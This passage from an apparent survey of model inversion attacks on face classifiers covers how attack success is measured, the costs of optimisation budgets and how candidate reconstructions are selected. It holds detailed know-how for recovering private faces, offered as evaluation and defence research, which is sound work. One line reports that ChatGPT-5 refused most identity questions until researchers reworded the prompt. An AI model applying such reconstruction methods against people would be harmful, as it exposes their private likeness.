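| IF-GMI | 81.5% | 0.71 | 48 | 0.419 |
| PLG-MI | 92.6% | 0.73 | 118 | 0.326 |
| GMI with LOMMA | 73.5% | 0.95 | 111 | 0.074 |
| C2FMI | 41.4% | 1.59 | 47 | 0.066 |

People chose Plug & Play images far more often than PLG-MI images, although PLG-MI had slightly higher attack accuracy and a slightly lower FaceNet distance. They also chose Mirror images more often than IF-GMI images, although Mirror scored much worse on both measures.

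The participants may have favoured realistic images. PLG-MI's images are much less realistic than those of the three attacks ranked above it, and someone asked to judge visual similarity to a photograph may reject a distorted face even if its features are right. Realism alone was not enough, however, because participants rarely chose C2FMI, whose images are as realistic as Plug & Play's but far from the right person. The study also asked participants only to pick the best three images, so an attack could rank first without producing a face that a friend of the person would recognise.

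### Failed reconstructions as adversarial examples

The most direct challenge to attack accuracy is *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025). Ho, Koh and colleagues argue there that many apparent successes are false positives, which the evaluation classifier accepts although they do not look like the person.

Their explanation draws on research into adversarial examples, inputs built to fool a classifier. In the familiar kind, called Type II, someone changes an image imperceptibly and the classifier's answer changes. A Type I adversarial example works the other way round: the image changes so much that it no longer shows the same thing, but the classifier's answer stays the same. If $f$ is the classifier, $f_{\text{oracle}}$ an ideal judge and $x'$ the altered version of $x$, then

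$$f(x') = f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f_{\text{oracle}}(x') \neq f_{\text{oracle}}(x)$$

A failed reconstruction that the target model still assigns to the right person is like an adversarial example. Both are made by adjusting an input to maximise a fixed classifier's score. Adversarial examples built for one network often fool others trained on similar data for the same task. The evaluation classifier is such a network, so a failed reconstruction may fool it too.

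Meeting both conditions proves little by itself, because an ordinary, unoptimised photograph of a stranger also meets them if the classifier mistakes the stranger for person 17. The evidence for adversarial features has to come from the experiment that Ho and colleagues ran next.

In one experiment, researchers used Plug & Play to attack a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub and collected the reconstructions that did not show the right person. As a control, they took the same number of real photographs from FFHQ and labeled each with a random FaceScrub identity. They then measured how often an evaluation classifier matched the images in each set to their supposed identities.

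| Attack and private data | Evaluation classifier | Failed reconstructions accepted | Natural photographs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play, FaceScrub | Inception-v3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| Plug & Play, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | FaceNet | 97.55% | 0.00% |

The failed reconstructions contain something specific to the person that both networks detect. Ho and colleagues conclude that many contain Type I adversarial features, patterns that carry over from one network to the other without making the face look like that person.

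Partial likeness could also explain some of the gap. Unlike a random stranger, a failed reconstruction may have person 17's jaw and hairline but the wrong eyes. That could be enough for a classifier choosing among 530 people to pick her, even though anyone who knows her would say it is somebody else. A fairer control would use strangers who resemble her, such as those whose public photographs an independent face recogniser places closest to her. If the evaluation classifier rejected most of those photographs but accepted reconstructions that the recogniser places equally far from her, the case for adversarial features would be much stronger.

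### Rescoring 27 attacks

Ho and colleagues propose replacing the evaluation classifier with a multimodal language model, which takes both images and text. Such a model is trained on broad data for general use, so patterns that fool a face classifier should be less likely to fool it. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave the model each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and asked whether the images showed the same person. They instructed it to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyle and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. Judging 71,880 reconstructions cost about $21.

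The comparison covered 27 combinations of attack, target model and data, four of them with defended models. Gemini accepted fewer reconstructions than the evaluation classifier in all 27, but the gap varied greatly.

| Attack | Private data | Public data | Target model | Attack accuracy | Accepted by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play | FaceScrub | FFHQ | ResNet-18 | 91.39% | 28.37% |
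| Plug & Play | FaceScrub | FFHQ | MaxViT | 79.48% | 30.19% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | ResNet-18 | 95.85% | 34.46% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | ResNet-18 | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA | VGG-16 | 98.73% | 73.73% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | VGG-16 | 88.67% | 48.47% |
| KEDMI | CelebA | FFHQ | VGG-16 | 42.47% | 38.07% |
| Plug & Play | Stanford Dogs | AFHQ | ResNeSt-101 | 81.98% | 74.58% |

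Take 1,000 reconstructions from the first row and treat Gemini's answers as correct. About 284 are then good and 716 bad. The evaluation classifier accepts 94.58% of the good ones, or 268, and 90.09% of the bad ones, or 645. Of the 913 images it accepts, the share that are good is

$$\frac{0.2837 \times 0.9458}{0.2837 \times 0.9458 + 0.7163 \times 0.9009} \approx 29.4\%$$

Picking images at random would give 28.4%. On these labels, the classifier's approval says almost nothing about whether a reconstruction looks like the person.

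The choice of measure also affects how models rank. MaxViT resists Plug & Play better than ResNet-18 by attack accuracy, but leaks slightly more by Gemini's count. Attack accuracy can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Training only the later layers of a ResNet-101 on the private data cut attack accuracy from 84.7% to 34.2%, but the share of reconstructions that Gemini accepted fell only from 28.7% to 25.1%.

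For dog breeds, the two scores differ by only about 7 points. This makes sense because any realistic poodle is a good likeness of its class, while a realistic face usually doesn't resemble the target person. The MetFaces result is harder to interpret. Qiu and colleagues found that IF-GMI still worked well against a CelebA model when the public data were works of art, and the FaceNet distances supported this finding. Gemini's score of 1.56% casts doubt on how much the reconstructions visibly resembled their targets, but a generator trained on paintings produces faces that look painted, and the prompt did not ask Gemini to allow for artistic style.

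### How reliable the new judge is

Gemini made few mistakes on pairs of real photographs. It accepted 93.84% of FaceScrub pairs showing the same person and 4.41% of pairs showing different people. On CelebA, the figures were 94.88% and 8.25%.

Gemini accepted more reconstructions than people did in a test by Ho and colleagues. The researchers had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions from ten setups and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 59 of the 62 images that people considered good (95.16%) and 35 of the 153 they considered bad (22.88%). More than a third of the 94 images it accepted were therefore ones that people had considered bad.

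These errors matter when few reconstructions are good. If Gemini accepts a share $a$ of good images and $b$ of bad ones, and says yes to a share $y$ overall, the true share of good images is

$$g = \frac{y-b}{a-b}$$

For Plug & Play on ResNet-18, $y$ is 0.2837. This makes $g$ about 27% with the error rates from real FaceScrub photographs, but only about 8% with those from the human-labelled reconstructions. Neither figure is reliable, because the error rates evidently differ between setups. Gemini accepted only 1.56% of the MetFaces reconstructions, so it can't have been accepting 22.88% of the bad ones there. Still, the calculation shows that Gemini's 28.37% may be too high.

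In another comparison with human labels, Ho and colleagues report that Gemini wrongly accepted 15.13% of bad reconstructions and the evaluation classifier 43.70%. The classifier's rate is almost three times as high, which supports their main claim. But it is also far below the 90.09% in the worked example, and when Gemini supplied the labels, the classifier's rate was higher than 43.70% in 22 of the 23 undefended setups. The mixture of attacks in the human sample may explain the difference. Until someone repeats the human labelling for each setup, the most extreme false-positive rates depend on Gemini's labels alone.

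The results were fairly stable when Ho and colleagues varied the procedure for the first setup. Different reference photographs gave 27.93%, with a standard deviation of 0.38 points, and a newer version of Gemini gave 29.08%. Rephrasing the question changed the results more, with a standard deviation of 3.21 points. ChatGPT-5 needed a different prompt because it refused almost 80% of the questions about real photographs. After the researchers removed the wording about identity, it refused under 2% and was about as accurate as Gemini.

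None of these tests covers partial likeness well. Ho and colleagues discarded the 85 images on which the four people split evenly, and these are the most likely to show only some of a person's features. A face with the right jaw and wrong eyes also gets the same yes-or-no label as a stranger's. Sun and colleagues used yes-or-no labels too, but acknowledge that leakage is a matter of degree. A face that neither Gemini nor a friend would accept as a portrait could still help an attacker pick a suspect from a list of 530 people. The evaluation classifier's forced choice is closer to this threat, provided that a person or an independent recogniser can make the same choice from the image. The usual classifier can also miss likenesses, since Smith and colleagues found that an adversarially trained one accepted many more of the same reconstructions from some models.

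Comparative questions capture degrees of likeness better. Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a private CelebA photograph with six reconstructions, each from a model trained on a different number of images, and asked which was most similar. They repeated the question five times for each of 1,000 photographs. For the GMI attack, the reconstruction from the model trained on 1,000 images won the majority vote 349 times, and the one from the model trained on 20,000 images won 54 times. FID and structural similarity scores had both been better for the larger training set. This method can show that one blurry face is closer to the original than another, but like the study by Qiu and colleagues, it doesn't show whether the closest one is recognisable.

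*Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) extends model inversion to models that answer questions about images. It reports separate attack accuracies as judged by a conventional classifier, a multimodal model and human participants.

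## What a larger optimisation budget buys

An attacker with spare computing time can use it for a better generator, more candidates, more steps per candidate, or closer checks of the finished images. These uses differ in value, and a single figure in seconds doesn't show which ones the attacker chose.

### Where the computing time goes

Suppose an attacker wants to reconstruct all $K$ classes of a target model. The total cost is roughly

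$$C = \frac{C_{\text{prior}}}{M} + K\,\big(s\,a + n\,t\,b + r\,d\big)$$

- $C_{\text{prior}}$ is the cost of preparing the prior, which is mostly the cost of training a generator. If the same generator works against $M$ target models, each of them bears only a share. PLG-MI and KEDMI need a new GAN for every target, so $M$ is 1. An attacker who downloads a generator pays almost nothing.
- $s\,a$ is the cost of initial selection, in which the attacker generates and scores $s$ images per class, at a cost of $a$ each, to decide which ones to optimise.
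- $n\,t\,b$ is the cost of the search itself, with $n$ candidates, $t$ steps for each and a cost of $b$ per update. The product $nt$ is the optimisation budget.
- $r\,d$ is the cost of final selection, in which the attacker scores the finished images another $r$ times, at a cost of $d$ each, to decide which to keep.

Struppek and colleagues describe most of the computation that Plug & Play uses. Against a FaceScrub model, they generated 2,000 images, scored each one and its mirror image, and used the same scores for all 530 people, so initial selection took fewer than four images per person. They then optimised 200 candidates per person for 50 steps, a total of 10,000 updates. For final selection, they cut 100 random patches from each optimised image, which required 20,000 more passes through the target model, and kept the best 50 images.

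Each update requires a forward and a backward pass through both the generator and the target model. The attacker doesn't need gradients for the weights, so a backward pass takes about as long as a forward one. The target model therefore uses roughly as much compute in final selection as in the whole optimisation. Even so, the optimisation probably accounts for most of the total compute, because the generator produces 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images and the target model's input is only 224 by 224.

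With a smaller generator, Plug & Play took about five minutes per class to produce 200 candidates on one GPU, or about 30 milliseconds per update. With the same generator, VMI took 35 minutes per class using normal distributions and two hours using flows. Attacking 530 people would therefore take 44 hours with Plug & Play, 13 days with VMI using normal distributions, and 44 days with VMI using flows. These times exclude training the generator, which ran on four GPUs until they had processed 25 million images.

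### Seconds per class

Qiu and colleagues timed 14 attacks in MIBench. The table lists ten, with the time each would take to attack the 530 people in FaceScrub one after another. RLB-MI, an attack from 2023, uses only confidence scores and trains a reinforcement-learning agent to search for latent vectors.

| Attack | Seconds per class | 530 people | Attack accuracy, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror (white-box) | 43 | 6 hours | 31.1% |
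| PLG-MI | 59 | 9 hours | 99.8% |
| KEDMI | 73 | 11 hours | 40.4% |
| GMI | 78 | 11 hours | 15.3% |
| IF-GMI | 83 | 12 hours | 79.7% |
| Plug & Play | 124 | 18 hours | 84.4% |
| KEDMI with LOMMA | 127 | 19 hours | 71.1% |
| GMI with LOMMA | 133 | 20 hours | 55.7% |
| VMI | 5,910 | 36 days | 16.8% (CelebA) |
| RLB-MI | 10,633 | 65 days | 78.0% (CelebA) |

Qiu and colleagues do not give the image resolution for these times or say whether they include training the generator. Their toolbox treats GAN training as a separate first stage, and 59 seconds per class would be surprisingly short for PLG-MI if it included training a new conditional GAN, so the times probably cover only the search. The resolution was probably 64 by 64, at least for VMI and RLB-MI, which they ran only at that size. Because these two attacks are so slow, they were tested on only 100 people from CelebA, with public images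 from the same dataset, so their accuracies are not comparable with the others in the column.

They also call the two slow attacks relatively impractical in the real world. That is fair for a benchmark with hundreds of people, but somebody who wants one particular face needs only three hours for RLB-MI. An attacker can also work on different people in parallel. If the times refer to a single GPU, 16 of them would cut the 65 days to about four. (The number of queries may be a tighter limit for RLB-MI than the time.)

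Among the eight faster attacks, time is barely correlated with accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the slower attack is always more accurate and 0 if there is no relation, is 0.19 for the accuracies in the table and 0.17 for those at 224 by 224. With only eight attacks, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

LOMMA is probably only an apparent exception. Adding it to GMI or KEDMI makes the attack take about 1.7 times as long and raises accuracy by 40 and 31 points respectively, but the extra time presumably goes on its student networks, and LOMMA also changes the loss. The comparison gives no evidence that plain GMI would do as well if it ran for 133 seconds.

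The formula also shows why time per class alone doesn't determine which attack is faster overall. PLG-MI saves 65 seconds per class compared with Plug & Play, or 9.6 hours over 530 people, so it is faster overall only if the attacker can train its conditional GAN in less time than that. For a single victim, the training would have to take about a minute. Qiu and colleagues give no training times, so we can't tell which attack is faster for the whole database, but for one person Plug & Play surely is.

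### More candidates or more steps

Measuring the effect of a larger optimisation budget requires holding the attack fixed and varying only the budget. Qiu and colleagues did this on a small scale for Plug & Play, keeping the best five images per person each time.

| Candidates | Steps | Updates | Attack accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 43.3% ± 7.2 | 65.1% | 0.90 |
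| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 49.6% ± 6.7 | 69.8% | 0.85 |
| 20 | 600 | 12,000 | 84.4% ± 4.2 | 92.4% | 0.66 |

The last row almost exactly matches Plug & Play's result in the main low-resolution comparison, so these tests very likely used the same target model. If the 124 seconds per class also refer to that configuration, an update takes about 10 milliseconds and the shortest search takes about 10 seconds per person.

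Running twelve times as many steps nearly doubled attack accuracy. The FaceNet distance also fell, so the improvement isn't just an artefact of the evaluation classifier. Going from 20 to 50 candidates raised accuracy by 6.3 points, but the error bars overlap (36.1% to 50.5% and 42.9% to 56.3%), so this gain may be due to chance.

The long search used almost five times as many updates as the wide one, so its larger gain does not show that searching longer is better than searching wider. Adding candidates raised accuracy by 4.2 points per thousand extra updates, and adding steps raised it by 3.7, which is no real difference given the error bars. A fair test would compare equal budgets, such as 240 candidates for 50 steps against 20 candidates for 600. Three data points are also too few to show where the curve flattens. Accuracy may have stopped rising at step 200, in which case the last two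 thirds of the long search added nothing.

Widening the search alone might still not have reached 84%. Suppose every candidate had the same independent chance of success, and the attacker always recognised the successes. To get 43% accuracy among the best five of 20, that chance would have to be about 11%. Fifty candidates would then contain five or six successes on average, and accuracy among the best five would be about 87%. The actual figure was 49.6%, much closer to the 43% expected if the extra candidates had added nothing. Either the attacker often failed to pick the successes, or the failures were concentrated among people for whom hardly any candidate works. Both would limit how much a wider search can help.

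Struppek and colleagues' attack ran for only 50 steps, yet it was accurate on 90% to 95% of reconstructions across 13 FaceScrub models. They optimised 200 candidates for 50 steps each, which amounts to 10,000 updates, close to the 12,000 in the long search above, and they too kept one candidate in four. Two budgets of similar size therefore both gave high accuracy, although one was spent mostly on more candidates and the other mostly on more steps. The target models and resolutions were different, and the step sizes may have been, so this is only weak evidence that the total number of updates matters more than how they are divided. It does show that 50 steps can be enough. The effect of a given number of steps depends on the step size, and a better step size can raise accuracy without any extra steps.

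Researchers choose very different step counts. Peng and colleagues (2025) ran some low-resolution attacks for 1,200 steps, while Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Plug & Play for 50 steps on 100 target classes. A budget that is large enough for an ordinary network could be too small for a defended one, so anyone testing a defence should at least try a much longer run before calling the network private.

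### When extra steps buy nothing

When Struppek and colleagues compared Plug & Play with older attacks, they gave the older ones generous budgets.

| Attack | Search per person | Updates | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 50 candidates, 1,500 steps | 75,000 | 13.1% |
| KEDMI | 10 runs, 2,500 steps | 25,000 | 5.7% |
| Plug & Play | 200 candidates, 50 steps | 10,000 | 88.5% |

GMI made 7.5 times as many updates as Plug & Play and reached about a seventh of its accuracy. The update counts aren't directly comparable, because a step through GMI's small GAN takes much less computation than a step through Plug & Play's StyleGAN2. But this difference did not cause GMI's low accuracy. For KEDMI, the researchers also tried 500 and 1,500 steps with several learning rates, and none of these settings did better than 2,500 steps. The extra steps may have helped, but no number of steps they tried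 made the attack work well.

More steps help as long as the class score is still improving and a better score means a better likeness. With cross-entropy loss, the score can stall early. A weak generator may be unable to produce the right face. If the target model assigns high confidence to the wrong face, a longer search moves further towards that face. Both selection stages use the same confidence, so extra candidates or checks will not necessarily reveal the mistake.

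Reconstruction quality rises with optimisation time within a method, up to a point, but not across methods. Two attacks that each take 80 seconds per class can differ in their generator, their loss and the compute needed per update, and these differences affect quality far more than doubling or tripling the time.

Comparisons across datasets can make longer searches look harmful, because researchers use more steps on harder problems. Struppek and colleagues used 50 steps for FaceScrub with an FFHQ generator, 70 for CelebA or for a generator trained on art, and 100 for dog breeds. With the FFHQ generator and the same three architectures, accuracy was 93% to 95% on FaceScrub and 73% to 83% on CelebA. The 20 extra steps are unlikely to have caused the lower accuracy on CelebA, where the models had more people to tell apart and fewer photographs of each.

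A published step count may also be a limit that few searches reach. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing models, includes a ready-made version of the 2015 pixel attack, documented on its *model inversion* page. By default, this version allows 10,000 steps, twice the original limit, but stops once the model's confidence passes 0.99. A higher limit would not have helped the 2015 attack on softmax regression, which needed fewer than six steps on average. It also would not help against a deep network that is already 99% confident about a meaningless pattern.

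### Making each step cheaper

Attackers can also change how much computation each update takes. Peng and colleagues increased it by averaging gradients, which improved accuracy. Other recent work reduces it.

*Patch Rebirth* (2025) speeds up the inversion of vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and compare them. These comparisons take a lot of computation, and their number grows with the square of the number of patches. At several points during the search, the method sets aside the most important patches as finished partial images and continues with the rest, so the network has fewer patches to process. With 128 images per batch, it ran up to ten times as many steps per second as a method that processes the whole image throughout. It was up to twice as fast as an earlier method that discards unimportant patches, with up to 50% less arithmetic and 60% less GPU memory.

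*Patch Rebirth* generates synthetic images to train other networks, not to expose anyone's data. The images can be useful for training without resembling a private person. Faster steps would also help an attacker only if the search did not then need more of them.

Diffusion priors run many denoising steps for every update, so using fewer steps is another way to save compute. Zhou and colleagues describe DDMI (2025), an attack on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. DDMI uses a diffusion model condensed to generate an image in a single step. This lowers $b$ in the cost formula but raises $C_{\text{prior}}$, which suits an attacker who plans many reconstructions.

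### An automated assessment of risk and running time

Developers who want to test their own models face the same choice of budget. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool the researchers built to test military image classifiers before deployment. The tool attacks a classifier, then scores the reconstructions in four ways. Each score is a percentage, which the researchers call a "loss" because a higher value means more private information has leaked.

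- Quality loss is the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigns to the right class. Unlike the usual evaluation classifier, this one trains on data that do not overlap with the private data.
- Feature loss measures whether someone could guess the classes from captions. A vision-language model describes each reconstruction, and a text classifier infers the class from the description.
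- Label loss is the share of reconstructions that a vision-language model matches directly to the right class name.
- Model stealing loss measures how well the separate classifier recognises the private training images after further training on the reconstructions.

The tool combines the four scores $r_k$ into a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{WCAL} = \sum_{k=1}^{4}\omega_k\,r_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{4}\omega_k = 1$$

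Shumaker and colleagues weighted all four equally. They rated a model as low risk below 55%, medium risk from 55% to 65% and high risk above 65%.

They ran GMI in three configurations against a VGG16 network that sorts photographs into ten everyday classes, and produced ten reconstructions per class.

| Configuration | Iterations | Selection threshold | Time | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
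| A | 5,000 | 0.7 | 12.2 hours | 8.8 |
| B | 7,500 | 0.8 | 37.0 hours | 17.8 |
| C | 10,000 | 0.8 | 48.1 hours | 17.3 |

Shumaker and colleagues attribute the longer times mainly to the number of iterations and less to the stricter threshold, but their figures suggest the opposite for the step from A to B. Iterations rose by half while the time tripled, so the threshold probably accounts for a factor of about two, perhaps because the attack had to reject and repeat more attempts. From B to C only the iterations changed, and time rose almost in proportion.

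Configuration C scored highest on all four measures, with an average of 60.7%. The researchers conclude that more time and tuning may expose more private information, which seems right. But A and C differ in both iterations and threshold, so it is unclear which brought the improvement. Another attack, feature visualisation with a GAN prior, had a higher average on the same type of network, above 65%, because its label loss was higher, although C did better on quality and model stealing. The model was rated medium risk after two days of computation with C, but high risk under feature visualisation.

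In another experiment, the team used feature visualisation to produce 10, 50 or 100 reconstructions per class, running each configuration 30 times. The number of reconstructions made no significant difference to the scores, and the team concluded that producing more does not increase the risk. This result is almost inevitable for three of the four measures, because each is an average over all the images, and a larger sample estimates the same average more precisely without raising it. An attacker who makes 100 images and keeps the best five could still gain from the larger number. The fourth measure, model stealing loss, is the only one that more images could have improved directly, since they serve as training data, and it tended to fall.

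The tool's results on military vehicles varied widely by measure. Quality loss was 100%, but feature loss was 14.6%, label loss 25.8% and model stealing loss 23.3%. To test a worst case, the researchers then trained a new GAN on the private vehicle images and adapted the two vision-language models to the same images. The average of the four measures rose from 40.9% to 46.0%. Most of this increase may reflect more accurate scoring rather than better reconstructions, because the adapted captioning model described real vehicles correctly 70% of the time, up from 36%. Model stealing loss is the only measure that isolates the new GAN's effect reasonably well, because it does not use the vision-language models, and it rose by only three points.

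### What a cost report should contain

Zhou and colleagues observe that neither optimising each image separately nor training a decoder in advance is always the cheaper approach. They propose that researchers report the following:

- the number of targets, and the number of reconstructions and their quality;
- the number of iterations or samples, and any training of surrogate models;
- the hardware or the price of the service, with both elapsed time and GPU-hours;
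- the number of queries and any limits on their rate.

A comparison between attacks should also state what access each has to the model, how closely its public data match the private data, and whether it recovers a training example, an identity or only features of a class.

The MIBench timings give elapsed time per class, but they leave out generator training and do not tie each time to a particular GPU and step count. Shumaker and colleagues report iterations, hardware and elapsed time, but do not separate GAN training time from search time. Struppek and colleagues come closest to covering this list, since readers can use their counts to work out the number of updates and scoring passes for each person.

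The list covers reconstruction quality only at the budget the researchers chose, which can be misleading. In the Plug & Play tests, the same attack scored 43% or 84% depending on how long it ran. Reporting accuracy at several budgets, for example after 50, 200 and 600 steps, requires no more optimisation than the longest run, because the researchers can save the images along the way. If accuracy is still rising at the largest budget, the result is a lower bound on what that attack can recover.

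## Selecting candidates before and after optimisation

Plug & Play optimises 200 candidates for each person it targets and keeps the 50 that pass a test, so its attack accuracy covers only a quarter of its output. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) uses the same numbers.

### Choosing where to start

Optimised images tend to keep some features of the face they started from, so the choice of starting face matters. For initial selection, Struppek and colleagues pick each person's candidates from one shared pool of generated faces, with 2,000 for FaceScrub and 5,000 for CelebA, which has more people. They move each latent vector halfway towards the generator's average, a common way to avoid malformed faces that also makes the faces less varied. Each of FaceScrub's 530 people gets 200 starting points, so each face in the pool starts 53 searches on average.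 Someone with unusual features gets 200 even if none of them looks much like that person.

Other attacks select more strictly or run extra checks. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* keeps only the 16 vectors with the lowest loss out of 2,000. Fang and colleagues describe a variant that blanks out parts of each image in turn before scoring it. DiffMI, the diffusion attack on face embeddings, first filters its starting points, using a statistical test to reject latent vectors that do not resemble Gaussian noise and a face detector to reject images without a detectable face. The attacker can reuse the remaining pool for every target, each time choosing the $N$ vectors whose faces best match the stolen embedding. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *DiffMI* that the best starting face does not always lead to the best reconstruction, which is a reason to optimise several.

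### Testing the finished images

After optimisation, the target model is highly confident in nearly every candidate, so its plain confidence can no longer rank them. For final selection, Plug & Play instead ranks each image $x$ by the average confidence over its 100 random patches $T_i(x)$:

$$\bar{p}_c(x) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_c\big(T_i(x)\big)$$

Struppek and colleagues assume that a network's confidence in a true likeness drops less under cropping than its confidence in a misleading image. They took the idea from membership inference research, which had found that a network's predictions are more stable on its training examples than on other images. Each crop used for selection covers 50% to 90% of the image, and its width is 0.8 to 1.2 times its height. The crops used during optimisation cover at least 90%. Selection has to use more severe crops because a bad image may already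 have been optimised to withstand the milder ones.

In one demonstration, three faces that looked unlike the target person each had a confidence close to 1, but their average confidence over random crops was almost 0. This is an easy case, since the researchers made the three images with deliberately weakened attacks and picked them by hand. They also tried ranking candidates by how well their confidence remained high under random noise or adversarial changes. Neither method worked better than cropping, and both took more computation.

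### What each stage contributes

Struppek and colleagues measured the two stages separately by repeating their attack on a ResNeSt-101 trained on FaceScrub, leaving out one stage at a time. They replaced initial selection with a random choice of 200 of the 2,000 vectors, and they skipped final selection by scoring all 200 optimised images.

| Attack | Attack accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | FaceNet distance | Recall | Coverage |
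|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 93.95% | 99.21% | 0.720 | 0.006 | 0.149 |
| No initial selection | 90.25% | 98.43% | 0.760 | 0.019 | 0.151 |
| No final selection | 80.46% | 93.25% | 0.820 | 0.019 | 0.246 |

Final selection added 13.5 points of attack accuracy and initial selection added 3.7. The FaceNet distance also improved, so the gain does not depend on the evaluation classifier alone. The 3.7 points may understate the effect of initial selection, because the run without it still used final selection, which could discard candidates that had started badly. No run left out both stages.

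Final selection also discards many good images. Of 200 candidates per person, the evaluation classifier accepted about 161 on average. The 50 that the attack kept included about 47 of these, so the 150 it discarded included about 114, or 76%. If the failures had been spread evenly over the 530 people, a perfect test could have kept only successes. The 6% of kept images that failed must therefore come from mistakes in the test or from people with fewer than 50 successful candidates.

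Selection also seems to reduce variety. Removing initial selection tripled recall for the same number of images, although both recall values were tiny and coverage hardly changed. Coverage was higher without final selection, partly because 200 images can match more photographs than 50 can. Struppek and colleagues doubt that an attacker needs much variety, because one good likeness is enough to identify someone, whatever age or weather it shows.

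### How strict the test should be

Suppose each candidate succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ candidates succeeds is

$$1 - 0.7^n$$

which is 0.83 for 5 candidates and 0.999 for 20. But candidates for the same person tend to fail together, because they share a target model, a generator and often similar starting faces. Suppose the success rate is 0.55 for half of the people and 0.05 for the other half. The average is still 0.3, but the chance of at least one success is now only 0.60 with 5 candidates and 0.82 with 20. In the extreme case, every candidate succeeds for 30% of the people and none for the rest, and extra candidates add nothing. An attack accuracy of 30% could describe any of these situations, although they mean very different things for the people concerned.

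The attacker must also recognise the successes. If a test passes a share $a$ of the good images and $b$ of the bad ones, the share of good images among those that pass is

$$\frac{0.3\,a}{0.3\,a + 0.7\,b}$$

The table compares two invented thresholds for an attacker who wants five images of one person.

| Threshold | Good images passed | Bad images passed | Share of passed images that are good | Candidates needed for five passes |
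|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 50% | 45% | about 8 |
| Strict | 50% | 5% | 81% | about 27 |

The strict threshold requires more than three times as many candidates, and so more than three times as much computation to optimise them. The selected images may also resemble each other more. If the test passes good and bad images equally often, the extra computation is wasted, because the share of good images stays at 30% however strict the threshold is.

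Plug & Play has no fixed threshold and always keeps the top 50 candidates, so the attacker gets a full set for every person, even when all 200 candidates failed. With a minimum value of $\bar{p}_c$, the attacker might get no images of some people, but would know that the attack on those people had probably failed.

### Stopping at a confidence threshold

Some attacks also use a threshold to decide when to stop optimising. In *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, Struppek and colleagues tested this on a small network that sorts points on a plane into three classes. The attack started from a point in one class and stopped once the network's confidence in another class passed 95%. With ordinary training, the attack took 763 steps and ended 3.23 units from the nearest training point. When they trained the network with positive label smoothing, which aims for slightly less than full confidence in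 the correct class, the attack took 3,113 steps and ended 0.65 units away.

The same 95% confidence threshold therefore led to a much closer reconstruction on one network than on the other. Negative label smoothing, which penalises any confidence in the wrong classes, made the network so confident that the attack stopped after 53 steps, when the reconstruction was still far from the training data. When the researchers removed the threshold and ran every attack for 5,000 steps, the networks ranked in the same order, so stopping early was not the main reason for the poor results.

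For face embeddings, Wang and colleagues stop optimising a reconstruction once its similarity to the stolen embedding reaches the highest similarity that the target model gives to two different photographs of the same person. They chose a threshold well above the one the system uses to accept a match because reconstructions that barely pass often fail on other recognisers. Once similarity passed about 0.98, further steps barely improved the match on the target model and made the face less recognisable to other models.

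An attacker can set this threshold using public photographs of strangers, since such a system computes embeddings for any face. That does not work for a classifier with a fixed list of people, because the attacker has no photographs of them.

### The top-n rule for public images

PLG-MI selects public photographs and assigns them pseudo-labels before it trains its generator. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, label the $n$ highest-scoring photographs for each person. With $n = 30$ and 1,000 people, this gives 30,000 training images. The search then needs only five random starts of 600 steps each.

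The photographs chosen for a person clearly show other people, though usually of the same gender, hair colour and skin tone. Changing $n$ made no significant difference to the results. Like the top-50 rule in Plug & Play, the top-n rule selects a fixed number of images, however poor the matches are. With $n = 30$, each painted face in MetFaces would have to be chosen for about 22 of the 1,000 people on average.

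Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the network that guides the generator has to be the one under attack. They trained three networks on the same CelebA identities and used FaceScrub as public data. The table gives the attack accuracy for each combination of guiding network and attacked network.

| Network guiding the generator | Attack on VGG16 | Attack on Face.evoLVe | Attack on ResNet-152 |
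|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 55% | 76% | 81% |
| Face.evoLVe | 54% | 57% | 71% |
| ResNet-152 | 57% | 68% | 68% |

In five of the six mixed pairs, the attack did better than when the target model had guided its own generator. A PLG-MI generator can therefore be reused against other networks that recognise the same people. The results improved possibly because the two networks make different mistakes, so an image that scores well on both is less likely to depend on a flaw in one. VGG16 may also be a good guide, since it gave the best results against both other networks.

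### When confidence selects the wrong image

An attacker who uses only one network has no such protection, because a face that fools that network can pass both selection stages. *Confidently Wrong* shows that some defended models are highly confident even in faces of strangers, so plain confidence is a particularly poor guide for those models.

Struppek and colleagues used label smoothing to test how much an overconfident network harms each stage. For initial selection, they had each of three networks choose 50 starting faces per person from the same 10,000. The network with negative smoothing chose faces less like the right people than the ordinary network did, and the one with positive smoothing chose better ones. They then ran the optimisation on the ordinary network from all three sets, and the final results followed the same order.

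For final selection, each network ranked the same 200 optimised images per person. The differences had the same pattern but were small. Random cropping therefore seems to make the ranking fairly reliable even when the network is overconfident. But all three networks were trained to recognise the same people from the same photographs, so they might all rank the same misleading image highly.

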